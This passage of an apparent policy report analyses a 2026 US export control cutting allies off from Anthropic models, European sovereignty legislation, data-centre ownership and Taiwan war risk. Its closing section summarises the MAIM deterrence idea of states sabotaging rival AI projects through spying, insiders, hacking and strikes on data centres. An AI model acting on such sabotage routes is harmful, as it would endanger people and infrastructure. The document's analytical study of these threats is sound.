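The European Commission first responded by warning that the controls should not discriminate, according to a report published two days after the order (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman for tech sovereignty, accepted that powerful AI carried serious risks, but told Euronews, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). He also called the episode further proof that Europe needed more technology of its own.

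French politicians went further during the country's presidential campaign. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate and former interior minister, said that a nation dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, told RTL that the suspension would help Europe reduce its technological dependence (*L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West*, 2026).

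Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British companies were testing and hospitals were piloting. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so any such pilot was either very new or had started with early access.

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, that week. On June 17 they had lunch with about a dozen technology executives, including Amodei. President Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognized the dangers of frontier AI, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if foreign customers expected Washington to cut off their access.

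Most leaders still asked for more access to American models. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted all countries to have access to the technology but acknowledged that Europe had to catch up. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, reportedly argued that democracies needed frontier models to protect critical infrastructure, according to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*.

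Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, sounded more worried about dependence on foreign technology before the order than after it. When the Commission proposed its sovereignty package on June 3, she said Europe could not risk depending on others for the technology behind its hospitals and energy grids. At the Evian lunch, with Trump in the room, she said, "We use each other's trusted technology", according to The National (2026). She was asking Washington for a favor by then, so her softer words are not good evidence that she trusted it more. Public statements are a poor measure of trust because politicians gain from sounding alarmed when they campaign and friendly when they negotiate.

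### Trusted partners

Macron proposed giving "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to the most advanced models. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape rules and standards. Five days after the order cut Canadians off, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that Washington could lead the coalition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

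Fear of another cut-off gave these governments a reason to move closer to the supplier, at least in the short run, because they had no equivalent model of their own. The distrust argument does not predict this very well. But the governments wanted access on agreed terms, which suggests they no longer took it for granted.

The lunch produced no binding commitments, but G7 leaders agreed to share data and impartial evaluations of AI models and to use common standards in assessing them, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). They also encouraged their cybersecurity agencies to talk more. None of these measures would have prevented the order, since the US government could share its evaluations with France and still forbid French citizens to use the model. Bitter concludes that the other members intend to cooperate with the United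 States while pursuing independence from it.

### Austria's invitation

Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, wrote to Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission to suggest that the EU consider hosting Anthropic. Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* reported the letter on June 28, two days before Washington lifted the controls. Pröll offered the company "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values", and admitted that people would doubt whether the idea could work.

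A European office or data center would not have kept the models online. The order covered reexports and transfers within foreign countries as well as exports from the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). If Anthropic had kept a copy of Fable 5 in Vienna, it would still have needed an American license to give an Austrian company access.

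Besides moving its office, Anthropic would probably have needed foreign ownership, models developed outside the United States and compute that didn't depend on American cloud companies or chips to escape American authority. Even then, the United States could have used the foreign direct product rule against Anthropic's suppliers. Pröll's letter is better evidence of how alarmed one allied government was than of a practical way to escape that authority.

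### What governments and buyers did

At the G7 summit, Macron promised to increase funding for France's own AI industry in case international cooperation broke down. This was the closest any leader there came to hedging in direct response to the order, though a budget with a specific figure would be stronger evidence than a promise.

Several other measures that look like responses to the order predate it. The Commission had proposed its sovereignty package nine days earlier. In the week of the order, Canada published an AI strategy that promised to strengthen its sovereignty and give Canadians a choice of AI tools. Bitter cites two older programs as signs that G7 members are becoming more independent: InvestAI, an EU investment program announced in February 2025, and PROQCIMA, a French program begun in 2024 for quantum computers, which would not have replaced Fable 5.

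The order may have made such programs easier to fund. Bertuzzi noted at the time that European governments disagreed about how much to spend on reducing dependence, and the sudden cut-off gave supporters of higher spending a clear example. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, described the mood as general anxiety and "a desire to do something about it, whatever that is".

The EU was also preparing to join the American-led Pax Silica when the order came. Staying out would have required the EU to give something up and would have been hard to explain except by distrust. Speeches about sovereignty are weaker evidence of distrust, because they require almost no sacrifice and European leaders were already giving them before June.

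In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that could call the two models and be ready to reroute it. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, told Bracy that companies should plan for AI models becoming unavailable, as they already do for other disruptions.

Following this advice costs much less than building a national model. A company can keep a second supplier ready and switch within days. But the second supplier has to be one that the US government can't restrict. DW reported that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A European company that switched from one American developer to another would therefore have reduced its risk only a little.

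New purchases and contract renewals would be better evidence of buyers' trust than the lawyers' advice is. Surveys could also help if the same buyers answered the same questions before and after June. A survey taken only afterward would mix the effect of Washington's order with that of years of earlier complaints about American technology companies.

### How much should one cut-off change an ally's mind?

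A government that lost access in June had to judge whether Washington was coercive (willing to use access as leverage) or only worried about security. In the earlier example of a government watching its supplier, one cut-off raised the probability that the supplier was coercive from 5 to 51 percent. The increase was that large because the example assumed that a restrained supplier would almost never cut anyone off.

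The June order is different, because a restrained government might also have reacted to a security warning. Suppose that a restrained government had a 10 percent chance of ordering such a shutdown during the year, and a coercive one a 20 percent chance. An ally that started at 5 percent would then put the probability that Washington was coercive at

(0.05 × 20%) / (0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 10%) ≈ 9.5%

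That change is modest, but few allies started with so much trust. Trump had launched a global trade war and threatened to leave NATO and to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. An ally that already put the probability at 30 percent would raise it to about 46 percent on the same evidence. These numbers are illustrative. The effect of the order is hard to isolate because earlier disputes made it look worse, and some of the anger in June was surely about Greenland and tariffs.

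The direct loss was also small. In the earlier example, state B would lose $50 billion in a cut-off. If that loss were spread evenly over a year, a cut-off of 19 days would cost

$50 billion × 19/365 ≈ $2.6 billion

On those assumptions, state B would not pay the extra $3 billion a year for its own supply even if it expected a shutdown like this every year. The estimated loss from the shutdown is probably too high, since users kept access to Anthropic's other models and had barely begun to rely on the new ones. Hedging after June is therefore rational only if a state fears a longer or broader cutoff, such as the loss of cloud services that hospitals use.

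The order made that fear more reasonable. It showed that a company would comply the same evening, that the government would include close allies in a cutoff, and that neither could exempt them at short notice. A health ministry that had expected weeks of warning would need to revise its plans, whatever it thought of Washington's motives.

### The EU's cybersecurity agency waits

The longest delay came after the government had lifted the controls. On June 30 Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on when its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, could have Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported on September 10 that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had gained access about three months after the model was released to selected partners.

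The shutdown accounts for less than three weeks of that wait. Anthropic's caution with a powerful hacking tool may explain some of the rest, though the White House was also gaining more say over who received new models. Approved American organizations had more than two months to use Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws before ENISA could start.

For a security agency, such a delay may matter more than a brief shutdown of a public chatbot. Attackers can exploit the same flaws in European and American software, so the side that finds them later is exposed for longer. ENISA nevertheless accepted access to Mythos 5, which made it another user that Washington could cut off.

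## Are separate digital blocs forming?

Countries could come to trust their suppliers much less without forming digital blocs, since a government can hedge against American suppliers and still not join a rival camp. Indonesia, for example, can join a Chinese-led organization while its companies rent cloud services from Amazon.

### What would count as a bloc

Members of a bloc would buy most of their chips, cloud services and models from the same companies. They would follow common, binding rules, for example on security or exports. They would also exclude the other side by refusing its products or refusing to sell to it.

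Sharing suppliers is weak evidence on its own that countries form a bloc, because most of the world uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services, including countries that have poor relations with the United States. Restrictions on outside suppliers are stronger evidence, since a state may have to pay more or accept a worse product to avoid those suppliers.

The Cold War had all three signs. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to agree on which technology not to sell to the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto an exception. The Soviet Union and its allies built a common line of computers, largely copied from IBM's.

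### The American side

Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, began in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia signed its declaration at the start, followed by Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in January 2026 and India in February. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, as saying the coalition would ensure that "aligned partners build the AI ecosystem of tomorrow", from minerals and energy to models.

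The declaration is a statement of intent, not a treaty. Its signatories say they will protect sensitive technology from countries of concern, coordinate on supplies of minerals and chips, and look for joint investments. It does not guarantee them American chips or models, and signing it has not reliably protected their access. Japan and Britain had both signed before the order of June 2026 cut off their citizens. Singapore was a founding signatory, and in November the United States put it on the list of five countries that need licenses for advanced chips.

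In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Consortia of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The US government supports the packages it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help, though the sales still need any license that export law requires. A foreign government that bought a whole package would depend on American companies for every layer of the AI stack.

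Deals in the Gulf show what such packages can look like, although the largest predate the program. In May 2025 G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

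To secure American supply, G42 had already sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. This is the clearest case of the American side limiting outsiders, but the limit came from a negotiation over one company rather than a rule that all members of a coalition follow.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies had some role in 93 percent of AI projects by value. But American suppliers had this reach long before Pax Silica, and it extends to many countries that have not signed.

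### The Chinese side

China presents the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which had 38 founding members by November, as a forum for cooperation, common standards and help for poorer countries. But some member governments also buy American technology. Kazakhstan, one of the first to sign, had made a preliminary agreement in November 2025 to buy about $2 billion of Nvidia chips. Indonesia also signed, and its companies use Nvidia chips.

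China's technology has spread furthest through open-weight models. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, estimated that Chinese models accounted for 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American models. Downloads are a loose measure of use because one developer can download the same model many times. They also exclude closed models, where American companies are far ahead in revenue.

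This kind of popularity does little to build a bloc, because anyone can run a Chinese open model on American chips. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI program built a new version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen instead of Meta's Llama. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration the next month. A country that builds on Qwen may come to rely on Alibaba for future versions, but it can keep using the version it has.

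Chinese cloud companies have a much smaller presence abroad. Chinese firms operated 6 percent of the projects that Richardson and colleagues found outside China, but those projects made up only 1 percent of the investment value. They were most common in African countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Senegal, and in South Asia. The figures probably miss some Chinese investment, since public information on it is scarce. But China makes too few AI chips for its own companies, so it has few to sell abroad.

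China by itself looks more like a separate digital bloc than the organization it founded does. It has discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips that the US government was willing to let them buy, and it promotes slower domestic chips instead. The organization's other founding members have made no comparable sacrifice.

### The European bill

Europe may be the first of the three to adopt binding rules on whose cloud services governments can buy. In June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act as part of its sovereignty package.

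The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) addresses a European cloud market in which three hyperscalers from outside the EU have a combined share of more than 70 percent. European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission wants to raise that share by 2035 and to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years.

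For public buyers, the bill would create four "Union assurance levels". A provider at any level must be established in the EU and keep customers' data there by default. The other main requirements are these:

| Level | Which providers qualify | Main additional requirements | Who assesses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU and most foreign-owned providers | Current security standards, disclosure of subcontractors | The provider, usually with a check by a national authority |
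| 2 | EU providers, and foreign-owned ones that can block interference from abroad | Staff and technical support in the EU, a security certificate, a plan for replacing foreign software | Independent auditors and national authorities |
| 3 | EU-controlled providers, and some from approved countries | Staff who are EU citizens | Independent auditors and national authorities |
| 4 | EU-controlled providers only | The highest security certificate, no foreign control over how the software develops | Independent auditors and national authorities |

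The second level is the most important for American companies. According to the annex the European Commission published with the bill, a foreign-owned provider must show that it can prevent its home government from reading customers' data or disrupting the service. It must also show that its owners cannot make it apply foreign sanctions that have no basis in EU or national law. These requirements match the powers the United States has under the CLOUD Act and its sanctions law.

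Microsoft or Amazon could probably meet these requirements if auditors accept encryption, separate European subsidiaries and contractual promises, but probably not if auditors ask whether the American parent could lawfully refuse an order from the US government. A German company that runs Microsoft's software on its own machines, as SAP's Delos Cloud does, might reach level 3, which allows foreign software if the provider has checked it and has a plan to replace it. It would fail level 4 because Microsoft controls the software's development.

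Chinese companies would face a barrier even at level 1. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that no law in its home country requires it to report software flaws to the state before they are known to have been exploited. A Chinese law has required this since 2021, and gives companies 48 hours to report flaws in their products. Huawei and Alibaba would therefore probably fail at every level, however well they ran their European subsidiaries. Of everything in the bill, this provision most resembles a division into blocs, because it would almost close a market to Chinese companies. It has received less attention than the dispute over American companies.

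### Which contracts the bill covers

Governments and EU institutions would have a year after the law took effect to assess which of their activities help preserve "public order" in defense, policing, justice, border control and sectors such as energy and health. They would then choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. Every other public body would have to use a service of at least level 1. A public body that had to change provider because of an assessment would have up to 12 months to move.

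A public buyer could still choose a provider outside the system if no provider within it was suitable, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would impose a "disproportionate cost". The bill does not define that term, and European providers are often more expensive or offer fewer services, so the cost exception could matter a great deal.

Private companies in critical sectors could carry out similar assessments voluntarily. The Commission could later require some of them to do so and to reduce the risks they found. The bill would also require public buyers of innovative cloud services or AI to give some credit to bidders who use European technology, but this credit could not determine who won the contract.

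The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) confirms that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on the text as equals. By early December neither had settled its position. *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* (Cattan, 2026) reported that the Parliament's two lead negotiators had drafted amendments and that the Council's Irish presidency had written two sets, not yet public.

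The negotiators' draft would strengthen the audits, narrow the gap between duties for public bodies and private companies, and make authorities justify buying closed software when open-source software exists. Cattan supports these changes and urges the rest of the Parliament not to return to the Commission's version. Even if both institutions agreed quickly, a public body might not have to leave its provider until about two years after the law took effect.

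### Too strict or too weak?

Business groups are divided over the bill, largely by where their members are based. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that several EU organizations support it, while most of those calling it discriminatory are from outside the EU. Connect Europe (2026), which represents large European telecom operators, welcomed the bill and asked for measures that "create real market opportunities for European providers".

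Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, argues against the bill on behalf of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google. Peters says the bill excludes trusted companies because of where they are headquartered and forces users to accept worse products, and that national assessments could produce 27 different sets of restrictions. The group would prefer technical security tests that apply equally to every provider.

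The association's most specific complaint is about the criteria for "associated" countries, whose companies could qualify for level 3. Such a country must have adequate data protection and an open cloud market. It must also have no way to make a provider cut off service or apply that country's sanctions, unless EU or national law accepts the measure. The association says that neither the EU itself nor any major technology-producing country meets this standard.

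That is probably right about sanctions, because nearly every large economy has laws that can force its companies to stop serving a customer. If the Commission applied the condition literally, even Japan might not meet it. But a technical test cannot replace the condition entirely, because Microsoft would have to obey a sanctions order however good its security was.

Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, argues that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo. Open Future is a European think tank that favors open-source software and public digital infrastructure. About 70 percent of public sector activities would need only level 1, which American providers can meet. Level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with American hyperscalers, and the Commission could later open level 3 to an associated country under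 political pressure. The bill also excludes hardware, so a provider could reach level 4 using only Nvidia chips.

A rough calculation suggests which charge is nearer the truth. Suppose that public bodies account for 20 percent of Europe's cloud spending, and that spending follows the same pattern as activities. The 30 percent of activities above level 1 would then amount to

20% × 30% = 6%

of the market. If all of that moved from American to European companies, the European share would rise from 15 to 21 percent. If only half the activities needed level 3 or 4, and American companies kept the rest, it would rise to 18 percent. The 20 percent is an assumption, and some of these contracts are already with European providers, which would make the gain smaller.

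On these figures, the bill would not shut American companies out of Europe or do much to change who dominates the market. The association's fears would become more realistic if the Commission extended the rules to banks and energy companies. But even a small guaranteed market could help European providers, because government contracts would give them steady income while they improved their services.

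The plan to build more data centers could undermine the aim of independence. Connect Europe warns that special zones with faster permits may favor the few large companies that can raise money quickly. If Amazon and Microsoft built most of the new capacity, Europe would have much more compute on its territory but would still depend just as much on American owners. The European Commission concedes that earlier rules on data protection and transfers "produced compliance solutions rather than concrete changes".

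If the bill passes, Europe will have common rules and some limits on outsiders, but mostly American suppliers.

### Who runs the data centers outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues provide the broadest test of whether building data centers at home reduces dependence on foreigners. They searched for projects in 193 countries in 2024 and found 775, some only planned, in 123 of them. These included supercomputers, government clouds and ordinary data centers. They asked an AI search tool about each country's "sovereign compute projects", then checked the sources by hand. For each project they recorded the operator (whoever ran the site or provided the cloud services) and how much money investors had announced.

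The projects were worth a combined $360 billion. Investment was used as a stand-in for computing capacity because few projects disclosed how many chips they had.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other domestic companies | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 0% |
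| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but accounted for almost half of the investment, so their data centers tended to be much larger. The share of investment under foreign operators was about 49 percent, and the domestic share was about 15 percent. The paper puts the foreign share at 53 percent because it adds the American and Chinese figures, but about four of the five percentage points under Chinese companies were inside China, where those companies are domestic.

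The unidentified operators make a bigger difference to the American share. It would remain 48 percent if none of them was American, but would be about 75 percent if they resembled the identified operators. Some of the projects without an identified operator were still planned and had not yet chosen one. The search question also mentioned "partnerships with large companies", which may have brought up more projects with American partners.

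The authors then estimated how much of the world's compute the US government might have a legal claim over. They took an industry estimate that 54 percent of capacity was in the United States, and added the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76, or 76 percent

Using the 75 percent share among identified operators would give a result of over 88 percent. Both figures measure legal reach, which is weaker than control because a host government can contest an American demand and the operator may fight it in court. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the recent boom in AI construction.

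Domestic companies had 19 percent of the investment in AI projects, more than their share overall, so some sovereignty projects put a local company in charge. That company can refuse a foreign government's request for data, and it will not close a customer's account merely because a foreign president has sanctioned the customer. But every AI project that disclosed its chips used processors designed in the United States.

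### Sovereignty as a product

American companies now sell governments products marketed as sovereign AI. Nvidia offers "AI factories", Microsoft offers sovereign clouds, and OpenAI helps countries build their own data centers. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, reports that researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI examined these offers in 2026 and concluded that they often still leave buyers reliant on American technology. Buyers gain more control over where their data is stored and which laws apply to it, but not over the chips and software that the systems run on.

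This agrees with what the data center review found about chips. The products may still be enough for a hospital that mainly wants to keep patients' records under its own country's law, but they will not meet the needs of a defense ministry that wants to survive an American embargo.

Yew and colleagues compare these sales to the oil concessions of the 20th century, in which Middle Eastern governments gave American and British companies exclusive rights to their land. The governments gained revenue and the promise of modernization, but foreigners kept the expertise and much of the control. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology a supplier transfers. A buyer could ask whether its own engineers can repair the system, retrain the model and change suppliers without the original supplier's help.

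The paper acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came to extract a resource while AI companies say they are bringing one. The buyers are also probably in a weaker position than the oil-producing states were. Several of those states took over their wells in the 1970s and kept pumping, whereas a state that took over a data center would have chips that age within a few years and no factory to make more.

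Some countries also want sovereign AI for reasons unrelated to cut-offs. Yew and colleagues describe how South Korea reacted when OpenAI's GPT-4 called the ownership of the Dokdo islands disputed. The South Korean government says the islands are Korean, and the answer encouraged efforts to build national models. A Korean model trained on Nvidia chips would address this concern, but it would not make the country more independent in hardware.

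### States that buy from both sides

The data center review by Richardson and colleagues suggests that the world is already splitting into digital blocs, but its data are incomplete. Of the investment that the review could link to an American or a Chinese operator, American operators accounted for all of it in 26 countries and Chinese operators for all of it in eight. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both. The comparison left out many projects because their operator or value was not public. Brazil is not among the five, although Amazon, Microsoft and Huawei all sell cloud services from data centers there.

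Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buy their best AI chips from America but have kept some Chinese suppliers. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and the oil company Saudi Aramco has said it uses DeepSeek's models. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's Qwen. K2 Think ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. The two governments have accepted American conditions on hardware while using Chinese models, which they can run without Chinese companies' help.

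India leans further toward the United States. It banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps in 2020 after a border clash, and it has signed Pax Silica. But in January 2025 its government said it would host DeepSeek's open models on Indian servers. India takes free Chinese models but keeps out many Chinese companies, so it is weaker evidence against a split than the Gulf states are.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, call this kind of strategy "managed interdependence". They both work for the consultancy Accenture and write in a personal capacity. In their model a government chooses how open to be to foreign technology, from 0 (completely closed) to 1 (fully connected). More openness brings benefits that gradually level off, but the risk from dependence rises steadily. The best choice is where one more step of openness adds as much risk as benefit. Their equations give

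O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

where O is openness, α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty, g and k describe the benefits of openness, p is the exposure that each step adds, and λ is how much the government fears that exposure.

With α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 4 and λp = 0.6, the best level of openness is about 0.58. It would fall to about 0.17 if a cut-off elsewhere doubled λp to 1.2, and rise to 0.75 if a second, independent supplier reduced λp to 0.5. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a government that fears a cut-off may buy from both sides instead of choosing one. The second supplier helps only if it would keep selling when the first one stopped.

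Buying from both the United States and China works best for models and cloud services, which China can offer, and poorly for advanced chips, which China can't yet supply in large numbers. The United States can therefore use chips to limit what other technology its customers buy from China, as Microsoft's deal with G42 showed. If Washington applied similar conditions to whole countries, states that now buy from both sides might have to choose between them.

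Brazil may be an early test of whether separate blocs are forming. TikTok, which belongs to China's ByteDance, plans a large data center in the northeastern state of Ceará. Under the American rule of November 2026, TikTok would probably need a US license for advanced chips there. Brazil had no say in being listed among the countries that need licenses, and if Washington refuses one, it could lose a major investment because the investor is Chinese-owned.

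## Does concentration make war or sabotage more likely?

States can distrust each other for decades without fighting, so a link between concentration and violence needs its own evidence. The most discussed danger is a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. A government might also sabotage a rival's AI project to stop that rival from winning, attack commercial data centers in a war that began for other reasons, or exploit security flaws that other governments don't know about.

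### Taiwan's silicon shield

China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. According to the theory of the "silicon shield", TSMC protects the island because China needs the company's chips and the United States has a reason to defend the company's plants. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Taiwan is counting on its technology, from advanced chips to drone swarms, to deter Beijing.

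A war would be extremely expensive for everyone. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics put the cost at about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of the world's annual output, and estimated these first-year losses of GDP:

| | World | Taiwan | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 10% | 40% | 17% | 7% |
| Blockade | 5% | 12% | 9% | 3% |

The consultancy Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, even before sanctions or a military response. Companies that need Taiwanese chips could lose up to $1.6 trillion in revenue. But China would lose much of its foreign trade in a war whatever happened to TSMC, so the 17 percent in Bloomberg's estimate overstates how much the chips themselves deter China.

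In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that the whole chip supply chain, most of which lies outside Taiwan, deters a Chinese invasion. They think the usual theory misidentifies the deterrent. If TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have more reason to invade, because it could seize the plants and run them. An invader can't run them because TSMC depends on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could also disable the most advanced machines remotely.

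This argument is convincing about conquest for profit, but China could also gain by destroying the plants or denying their output to others. American export controls strengthen that incentive because they already keep TSMC's best AI chips from most Chinese buyers, so China would lose less if the plants stopped. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese state think tank, said that China should seize TSMC if the West ever imposed sanctions like those on Russia. She doesn't make policy, but her remark shows that a Chinese strategist can consider the plants worth seizing.

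A war that stopped Taiwan's chip plants would be a slow and very destructive way for China to win an AI race. If the United States had seven times China's compute and got no new chips, while China's chip output started at 2 percent of the American level before the shutdown and tripled every year, China would need about four and a half years to catch up. Chips from Arizona, Intel and Samsung, which this calculation leaves out, would lengthen the wait.

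Beijing may not give chips much weight in its decisions about Taiwan. It shelled Taiwanese-held islands in 1954 and 1958, decades before TSMC existed, and fired missiles into waters near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, when TSMC was far less important. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 allows force if Taiwan secedes or if peaceful unification becomes impossible, and doesn't mention industry. China's main motive therefore seems political. Chips probably affect the timing and method of an attack, and whether America would respond, more than they affect China's wish to control the island.

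### What Arizona changes

President Trump said in October that TSMC was investing $265 billion in Arizona and that the United States would soon have half of the world's chip capacity. Taiwan's economy minister replied that he didn't know how Trump had calculated this, and that Taiwan would probably still make 70 to 80 percent of the chips in 2035, according to Global Times' *嫌台湾太远，美军方砸钱推芯片回流* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state outlet that tends to report Taiwanese anxiety about America, though it took most of these remarks from Taiwanese media. Both politicians have reasons to exaggerate, but the minister is probably closer on timing, since chip plants take years to build and fill.

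Chip plants in Arizona reduce what the United States would lose in a war over Taiwan. Many Taiwanese fear that Washington would then be less willing to fight for the island. A former TSMC engineer on Taipei's city council expects Taiwan's "silicon shield", the protection it gets from American reliance on its chips, to weaken within two to five years. But China would also gain less from attacking Taiwan, because an attack would do less damage to American AI. Some Americans would welcome a weaker shield for their own country's sake. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries about what the shield could commit the United States to.

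Chinese self-supply is more clearly dangerous, because it reduces what China would lose in a war and does nothing to reassure Taiwan. China's output is still too small to reduce those losses much. David Feith, the former official who testified on chip controls, told a Taipei audience in June that Taiwan's role in AI was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future, but that it would be worrying if Taiwan invested too little in its defense (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). His warning makes sense even if Taiwan's chip industry helps deter an attack, since nobody can know how much Beijing values the chips.

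### What studies of trade and war find

Economists and political scientists have tested for decades whether countries that trade more fight less. Solomon Polachek (1980) compared 30 countries from 1958 to 1967 and found that a doubling of trade between two of them was associated with about 20 percent less hostility. In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), Bruce Russett and John Oneal studied pairs of countries from 1886 to 1992. They measured trade between the two as a share of the less dependent country's economy, and found that an increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with about a 43 percent lower risk of a militarized dispute. For a pair with a 3 percent yearly risk, the risk would be 1.7 percent instead.

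Katherine Barbieri (1996) found the opposite for 1870 to 1938, when countries that depended heavily on each other were more likely to have disputes. Some of the disagreement comes from studying different periods and measuring dependence differently. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because countries trade less when they expect to fight. Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny (2004) allowed for trade and conflict to affect each other, and found that conflict reduced trade but trade didn't reduce conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) reanalyzed the data, took better account of countries' size and the distance between them, and again found that trade reduced conflict.

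The most useful result for AI comes from Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), who studied conflicts from 1950 to 2000. Two countries were less likely to fight if they traded a lot with each other, but more likely if they traded a lot with other countries. A country with many trading partners loses less when it fights one of them. Similarly, a state that pays for a second source of chips is safer from a cut-off, but it also has less to lose from a conflict with its first supplier.

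None of the estimates from these studies should be applied to AI. The studies count disputes ranging from threats to full wars, and most disputes kill nobody. They also measure trade by value, so a billion dollars of steel counts the same as a billion dollars of lithography machines. Pham and Scholten report from their own statistical study that trade still deters conflict, but that the effect depends on whether the goods come from chokepoints with no substitute. They note that Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its energy trade, then redirected its exports with manageable disruption. Their distinction fits AI much better than the older measures, but wars between major powers are so rare that even a good study provides little evidence about the United States and China.

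### Sabotage before a rival wins

Most trade-and-war research assumes that states fight over territory or policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a different motive, the fear that a rival close to building AI far beyond human ability could gain decisive superiority over every other state. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that other states would disable such a project before it succeeded, and that the threat of this would discourage any state from attempting one.

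"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would start with spying, then secretly degrade the training run through insiders or hacking. If that failed, it could openly attack the data center's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the building. The paper argues that this standoff already exists in outline, because data centers are large, fragile and hard to hide. To make it more stable, it recommends that governments state in advance what they would attack, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals verify what happens inside.

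For the threat to deter, rivals must be able to see a dangerous project in time and stop it from restarting. The state that runs the project must believe they would act. They also have to leave ordinary AI development alone, or there would be no reward for restraint. Finally, sabotage has to look less dangerous than letting the project finish. A simple condition for attacking is

q × d × D > r × W

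where q is the chance that the project would bring decisive superiority, d is the chance that sabotage would stop it, D is the loss if the rival wins, r is the chance that sabotage leads to war, and W is the loss from that war.

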